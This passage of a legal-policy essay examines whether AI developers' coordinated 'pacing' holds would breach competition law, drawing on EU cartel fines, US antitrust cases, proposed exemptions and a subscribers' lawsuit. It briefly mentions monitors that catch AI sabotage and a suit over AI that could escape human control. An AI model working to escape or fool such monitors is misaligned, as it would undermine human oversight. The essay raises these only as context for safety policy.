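A pacing agreement would have the same form, with every developer accepting a common date so that none had to fear a rival moving first. Its purpose would be the opposite, because AI developers would hold back their products until they had made them safer, whereas the carmakers held back safer equipment. A court that applied the per se rule might never consider that difference. Because the carmakers settled, no judge had to decide whether purpose would have mattered.

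European regulators have imposed heavy fines for similar conduct. In July 2016 the Commission fined the truck makers Volvo/Renault, Daimler, Iveco and DAF a total of about 2.93 billion euros. Between 1997 and 2011 they and MAN had coordinated their list prices, the timing of new emission technology and the passing on of its cost to customers. MAN was not fined because it had revealed the cartel. In 2017 the Commission fined Scania, which had refused to settle, 880 million euros. The Commission objected to rivals deciding together when to introduce the technology that emission rules required, even though the cartel did not help them evade those rules. Prices were a large part of the case, so it is weak evidence of how large the fines would have been for an agreement on timing alone.

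In its next case, in July 2021, the Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW 875 million euros for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. The case involved no price-fixing. Daimler avoided a fine by reporting the arrangement. Diesel cars use a fluid called AdBlue to remove nitrogen oxides from their exhaust, and a car with a larger tank can clean more exhaust between refills. From 2009 to 2014 the three companies agreed on tank sizes and refill distances, although the Commission found that they had the technology to exceed the legal standard. It reduced the fines by 20 per cent because it had never before punished a cartel solely for restricting technical development, so companies that do this in future should not expect the same reduction.

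The Commission also told the carmakers which parts of their cooperation were lawful. For example, they could standardise the tank's filler neck and jointly develop software to control the dose. An AI standards body could similarly agree on how a monitor reports its results without agreeing on how good anyone's monitor should be.

Both car cases suggest that drafters should use a standard to set a minimum for safety, never a maximum. Suppose one developer builds a monitor that catches far more sabotage than its rivals' monitors. If the members agree that nobody will introduce it until everyone can, they will have repeated the carmakers' offence, even if they call the agreement a safety standard.

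### Europe's exemption

Article 101 allows an otherwise illegal agreement that meets four conditions. The agreement must improve products or promote technical or economic progress, give consumers a fair share of the benefit, restrict competition no more than is indispensable, and leave substantial competition in place.

In 1999 the Commission applied this exemption to an agreement to withdraw products. Companies that made more than 90 per cent of the washing machines sold in the EU had agreed to stop making and importing the least energy-efficient models. The Commission counted the savings on buyers' electricity bills and the reduction in pollution, and calculated that the benefit to society was more than seven times the extra cost of the machines. The manufacturers still competed on price and could make their machines as efficient as they liked.

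The washing machine agreement is the most encouraging precedent for pacing. AI developers could argue that their customers would share in the benefit of a hold, because an AI disaster could harm them too. They could also argue that a joint hold is indispensable because no company can afford to wait alone, although Anthropic's six-week delay would count against that argument. But nobody can estimate how much a 60-day hold reduces the chance of a disaster as confidently as the washing machine makers could estimate savings in electricity and pollution. Companies have also had to assess their own agreements since 2004, when the Commission stopped granting exemptions in advance. If it later disagreed with the developers' assessment, they would have to prove that they had met all four conditions.

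### Safety as a defence

American courts are less open to this kind of argument. The National Society of Professional Engineers forbade its members to discuss prices with a client until the client had chosen an engineer. It argued that competitive bidding would lead to cheap, careless work and endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected this defence in 1978. It reasoned that Congress had decided competition was good for the public, so a private association that thought competition in its own field was too dangerous could not defend its rule on that ground and had to ask Congress for an exception.

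In 1990 the Court was just as strict with lawyers in Washington, D.C., who had refused to take cases for poor defendants until the city raised their fees. It held that the boycott was illegal per se, even though many people thought the fees were too low for a proper defence.

Lawyers for an AI company would probably argue that the engineers' case is different. A client who hires a cheap engineer can at least try to check the engineer's record, but the victims of an AI disaster might never have bought anything from the developer. Felstead thinks a court might therefore treat a monitored pause more leniently if a test result had started it. The engineers also banned bidding on all projects, even simple ones, while a hold under the sample clause covers only models that reach a trigger.

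Arguing that a shared safety test promotes competition would be better than arguing that competition is dangerous. Customers cannot compare the safety of two models if each company uses its own tests. A shared test would let them, which would give developers a reason to compete on safety. In National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States, the Supreme Court accepted that some professional rules promote competition, and a testing standard could be one of them. The argument is weaker for a fixed waiting period before release, which gives customers no new information.

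### Standards bodies that members abused

Courts have also punished abuses inside standards bodies. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers writes a widely used safety code for boilers. In 1971 a small company, Hydrolevel, was starting to win customers with a new device that cut off a boiler's fuel when the water fell too low. An executive of the leading manufacturer, McDonnell & Miller, was vice-chairman of the subcommittee responsible for that part of the code. He and the subcommittee's chairman helped to draft a letter asking the society about such devices, and the society passed the letter to the chairman. His reply implied that Hydrolevel's device was unsafe, and McDonnell & Miller's sales staff showed the reply to customers. Hydrolevel eventually went out of business.

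In 1982 the Supreme Court held the society liable because its volunteers had acted with its apparent authority, even though the society had not planned their actions or gained from them.

An AI authority would face the same temptation whenever someone asked it to interpret a trigger. Suppose a new developer compresses an existing model and asks whether the result counts as a new model. If an engineer on loan from a founding company writes an answer that delays the launch by three months, the developer could sue both the authority and the founding company. Giving such decisions to salaried staff with no stake in any developer, as proposed earlier to prevent capture, would also be a good legal precaution.

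The Supreme Court's next case concerned a 1980 vote by the National Fire Protection Association on whether its electrical code should allow plastic conduit, the tubing that protects wires inside walls. Manufacturers of steel conduit recruited 230 people to join the association and attend the meeting, and paid their expenses. The proposal lost by 394 votes to 390. A jury awarded Indian Head, a maker of plastic conduit, 3.8 million dollars in damages, before tripling.

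The steel companies had obeyed the association's rules. One of them, Allied Tube, also argued that it was in effect lobbying the government, because many states and cities turned the code into law. American competition law generally doesn't punish companies for asking a government to adopt a rule, even one that would harm their rivals. In 1988 the Court ruled that this protection did not cover packing a private association's meeting. It recognised that private standards can benefit everyone, but only if the body's procedures prevent members with an economic interest from biasing the standards.

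Pacing differs from both cases in that the developers would be restricting their own products as well as a competitor's. But the cases would apply directly if the founders chose a trigger that mostly affected other people's methods, such as a longer hold for open-weight models than the evidence justified. The balanced board described earlier would also reduce this risk, and it might help the body qualify for statutory protection.

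### What protection is available

| Protection | Effect on federal enforcers | Effect on private lawsuits | Would it cover a joint hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 law on standards bodies | Courts must use the rule of reason for the body | Actual instead of triple damages, for the body only | Uncertain, and not for the companies |
| Cooperative research act | Courts must use the rule of reason | Actual instead of triple damages | No |
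| Justice Department business review | The department states whether it intends to sue | None, though a court may find it persuasive | Only if the department agrees |
| 2014 cybersecurity statement | Reassurance about sharing technical threats | None, though a court may find it persuasive | No |
| Defense Production Act agreement | A legal defence | A legal defence | Possibly, with government approval |
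| Banks-Schiff bill | An exemption, if Congress passes it | An exemption, if Congress passes it | Apparently, for defined security risks |

The Standards Development Organization Advancement Act of 2004 protects a body that notifies the government within 90 days of starting work on a standard. The body must have open and balanced procedures, allow appeals and decide by consensus. Three developers meeting in private would probably not qualify. Even when a body qualifies, the companies that take part, which would be the main participants in a pacing agreement, can still face triple damages.

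The National Cooperative Research and Production Act covers companies that do research together. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, thinks the Act could cover joint safety testing, but notes that it expressly excludes agreements to restrict output. He suggests that Congress amend it to allow restrictions that demonstrably reduce a particular risk, under a process that is public, time-limited and open to review.

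In a business review, companies describe a plan to the Justice Department, which tells them whether it currently intends to challenge it. The department can later change its position. In 2015 it cleared a patent policy of the standards body IEEE, but in 2020, under a different president, it issued a second letter that backed away from the first. A review also doesn't prevent a customer or a state attorney general from suing.

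In the 2014 statement, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which share responsibility for federal competition law, reassured companies that they could exchange technical information about cyberattacks, such as the signatures of malicious software. According to a legal analysis published by Mondaq, the statement is a useful model for sharing AI vulnerabilities but probably doesn't settle anything about the pace of development or the timing of releases. Congress went further in 2015 with an outright exemption for sharing information about cyber threats, which Felstead would extend to AI or copy in a new law. The two agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration among competitors in December 2024, and by June 2026 they had opened a public inquiry on whether to issue new ones.

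The Defense Production Act offers the strongest protection of any law already in force. It allows the government to sponsor a voluntary agreement among companies and gives them a defence if they are sued for carrying it out. First, an official has to find a threat to national defence or preparedness, and the Attorney General has to find that no agreement less harmful to competition would do. Officials also attend the meetings and keep a record. In 2020 the government used this power to let medical suppliers coordinate during the pandemic.

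These conditions would suit a pacing agreement because they involve a public authority. But past agreements under the act have mostly aimed to increase supply, and a court might doubt that the act covers an agreement meant to hold products back. The administration would also have to support such an agreement. President Trump has dismissed the idea of AI taking over the world as a "HOAX", according to *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* (Tom's Hardware).

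### The Banks-Schiff bill

The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) is the closest thing to a purpose-built exemption. Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced the bill on 23 July, and it went to the Judiciary Committee (wtfvote.us, *A bill to establish the applicability of antitrust laws*, 2026). Its sponsors have presented it mainly as a defence against foreign attackers. *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (Office of Sen. Adam Schiff, 2026) emphasises distillation attacks, in which someone builds a model to imitate a better one by training it on that model's answers. A statement from the Office of Sen. Jim Banks (2026) describes a narrow safe harbour for sharing threat information and coordinating defences, which would leave the rules on price-fixing and monopolies in place.

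The exemption may also cover private agreements to delay or limit AI, according to an automated summary by the bill-tracking service PRIA. Companies would have to notify the Assistant Attorney General in writing, and a court could stop conduct that harmed competition or increased security risks. A machine-written summary is weak evidence of what a bill means, but an earlier text by Representative Bob Latta, one of the House sponsors, supports this reading. That text, the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, would have exempted companies that exchange information solely to coordinate strategies for reducing AI security risks, and it named delay as one such strategy.

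If the bill does cover delay, it would remove much of the legal obstacle to a hold. Whether a particular hold qualified would then depend mostly on the definition of a security risk. A hold after a model helped somebody attack a power grid would probably qualify, but one that only gave safety researchers more time might not.

The bill's prospects are uncertain. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators had at one point secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill. Any bill that Congress has not passed by early January lapses, and its sponsors must reintroduce it. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported that Democrats will then control both chambers. This will put Schiff in the majority, but many of his colleagues have promised to investigate AI companies and may be reluctant to grant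 them any exemption.

### The subscribers' lawsuit

The first test of the law came within a week of Amodei's September essay. On 18 September, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in federal court in northern California. According to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*, the plaintiffs live in Florida and California and want to represent paying subscribers across the country.

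Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that the plaintiffs allege the companies made their agreement largely in public on 12 September. Amodei published his essay that day, and Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis responded in favour. The plaintiffs also point to the employees' July letter as an early sign of coordination. They argue that slower progress makes a paid subscription less valuable.

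The plaintiffs are not against safety. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, warned that AI could kill everyone if profit-making companies control safety through private agreements. The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down by itself. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that they also do not object to the companies asking the government for regulation. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google And SpaceXAI Sued Over Alleged Deal* (2026) reports that they do not object to the companies requesting an exemption from competition law either. Accepting such requests weakens the plaintiffs' use of the July letter, which asked the government to act.

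To win, the plaintiffs have to prove that the companies agreed to something. Rivals may praise the same idea, and even behave alike, without making an agreement. The clearest commitment in Altman's reply to Amodei was to accept embedded evaluators, which does not in itself slow anything. Amodei's essay treated some forms of coordination as a future step that would need government help. CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* quotes his request for a "narrow waiver" to allow certain conversations about safety. The holds companies have announced since then differ in length and scope, which looks more like separate decisions than a common plan.

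The plaintiffs also have some useful evidence. Chris Lehane of OpenAI said in September that his company had been working on AI risks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks, according to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*. Conditional promises are also risky. If one company announces that it will slow down when its rivals do, and the rivals then announce that they will slow down too, a plaintiff can describe this as an offer and an acceptance. A company that wants to encourage others would be safer announcing what it will do whatever the others decide.

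So far the case has been about procedure. SpaceXAI asked to separate itself from the other defendants and take its dispute to private arbitration, and the plaintiffs opposed the request on 27 October (Koenig, 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). By 16 November the judge had refused to let the company separate itself (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*). That is the latest reported ruling as of early December, and it does not decide whether the companies made an agreement or whether one would be illegal.

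The developers also face a lawsuit with the opposite aim. Atkins (2026) reports in *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Suit To Halt 'Insane' AI Development* that on 12 November nonprofits asked a California state court to freeze the development of advanced AI that can escape human control. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are defendants in both cases. A court order to stop would solve their competition law problem, because obeying a court order is not a conspiracy.

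### Does AI need an exemption?

Competition officials from both parties doubt the case for an antitrust exemption. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC, said in September that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that the large developers want to keep competitors out. His predecessor, Lina Khan, wrote that existing laws already deal with dangerous products. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division under President Biden, argued that companies don't need to coordinate to make their products safe, and that genuine cooperation on safety needs no exemption because the law does not prohibit it.

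Stanley Woodward, who now heads the division, was more welcoming. On 17 September he said that the government was considering whether to update the 2014 guidance for AI, and that any frontier developer with a concern could have a meeting. According to Perfil, none had asked for one. By 7 October, Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reported that AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. That is a much larger request than the narrow waiver in Amodei's essay.

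Some lawmakers and smaller technology companies fear that an antitrust waiver would strengthen the largest developers, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request "a ruse". Altman also played down the need, writing that OpenAI, one of the supposed beneficiaries, did not have to wait for a waiver before starting work on safety. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Evan Miller, a lawyer at V&E, thinks that existing routes leave more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

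The two sides of this dispute are partly discussing different activities. Kanter and Miller are convincing on shared tests, incident reports and warnings about attacks, which companies can probably exchange today if they do not discuss prices or product plans. Their arguments do not settle whether a joint hold would be lawful. The Mondaq analysis, which is generally favourable to existing law, accepts that a coordinated slowdown raises greater concerns than sharing information about vulnerabilities.

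Supporters of an exemption also have a good reason to want more than guidance. Guidance describes what federal agencies intend to do, but it cannot bind the subscribers who have already sued or the attorneys general of 50 states. Felstead argues that a company's lawyers may advise against even a lawful agreement because defending it would take years.

The critics' best point is that an exemption is hard to keep narrow. Executives who meet to discuss a hold will learn when rivals expect to finish their next models, and they could use that to plan prices and launches. Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026) shows that officials were worried about this well before Amodei's essay. In April Omeed Assefi, then acting head of the antitrust division, said his staff discussed information-sharing among AI companies every day.

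A reasonable compromise would exempt particular holds rather than the whole industry. The companies would submit each hold's trigger, length and release condition to the Justice Department. A public official would attend their meetings, and the exemption would lapse after a year or so unless the department renewed it. The exemption would cover private lawsuits as well as federal ones, but would exclude any discussion of prices, customers or launch plans. Ferguson might accept the first step, because he voted against withdrawing the old collaboration guidelines in 2024. Congress would still have to pass any exemption that binds private plaintiffs.

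### Clauses in order of legal risk

Until Congress acts, drafters can reduce the legal risk by leaving as much as possible to each company and by sending sensitive information through a neutral party. Felstead finds the auditor version of coordinated pausing more defensible than a direct agreement because each developer contracts separately with the auditor. It becomes riskier when one company's failed test also makes its rivals pause. The sample clause that held Alder back avoids this problem because it affects only the model that reached the trigger. But it would still restrict output, and companies that adopted it together would take a real legal risk.

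Enforcing the agreement needs the same care. The heads of AI companies could safely compare monitoring scores for models already on sale, but scores for unreleased models would reveal when a rival was nearly ready to launch. If all the large cloud providers promised one another to refuse a developer that skipped a hold, the developer could accuse them of an illegal boycott. A provider would be safer if it decided independently to put that condition in its own contracts.

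The order below is a judgement based mainly on American law. A clause's position could change with its wording, and a government mandate would make even the last few much safer.

| Clause | Risk | Reason for its place |
|---|---|---|
| Shared definitions and test methods | Low | They help customers compare products, and nobody gives up a sale |
| Sharing vulnerabilities and incident reports | Low | The 2014 statement covers similar exchanges, provided that reports leave out product plans |
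| Each company publishes its own triggers and holds | Low | Each decides alone, unless it makes its promise depend on what rivals do |
| Certifying auditors | Low to moderate | Open criteria help everyone, but a biased refusal could repeat the Hydrolevel case |
| Minimum safeguards that any company may exceed | Moderate | They raise costs and may exclude small rivals, but each company still chooses its dates |
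| An auditor holds any model that reaches a common trigger | Moderate to high | It restricts output, though only for a model with a worrying result |
| The same fixed wait for every new frontier model | High | It delays every company's model whatever the tests find |
| One company's failed test also stops its rivals' models | High | It restricts companies whose own models have not failed |
| Cloud providers or chip suppliers jointly refuse a developer | High | A court may treat it as a boycott |
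| A common cap on training compute or the growth of capability | Very high | It directly limits how much better products may become |
| A promise not to exceed the minimum safeguards | Very high | The Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW for a similar agreement |
| Agreed release dates | Very high | Rivals would decide together when customers may buy, as the Justice Department accused the carmakers of doing |
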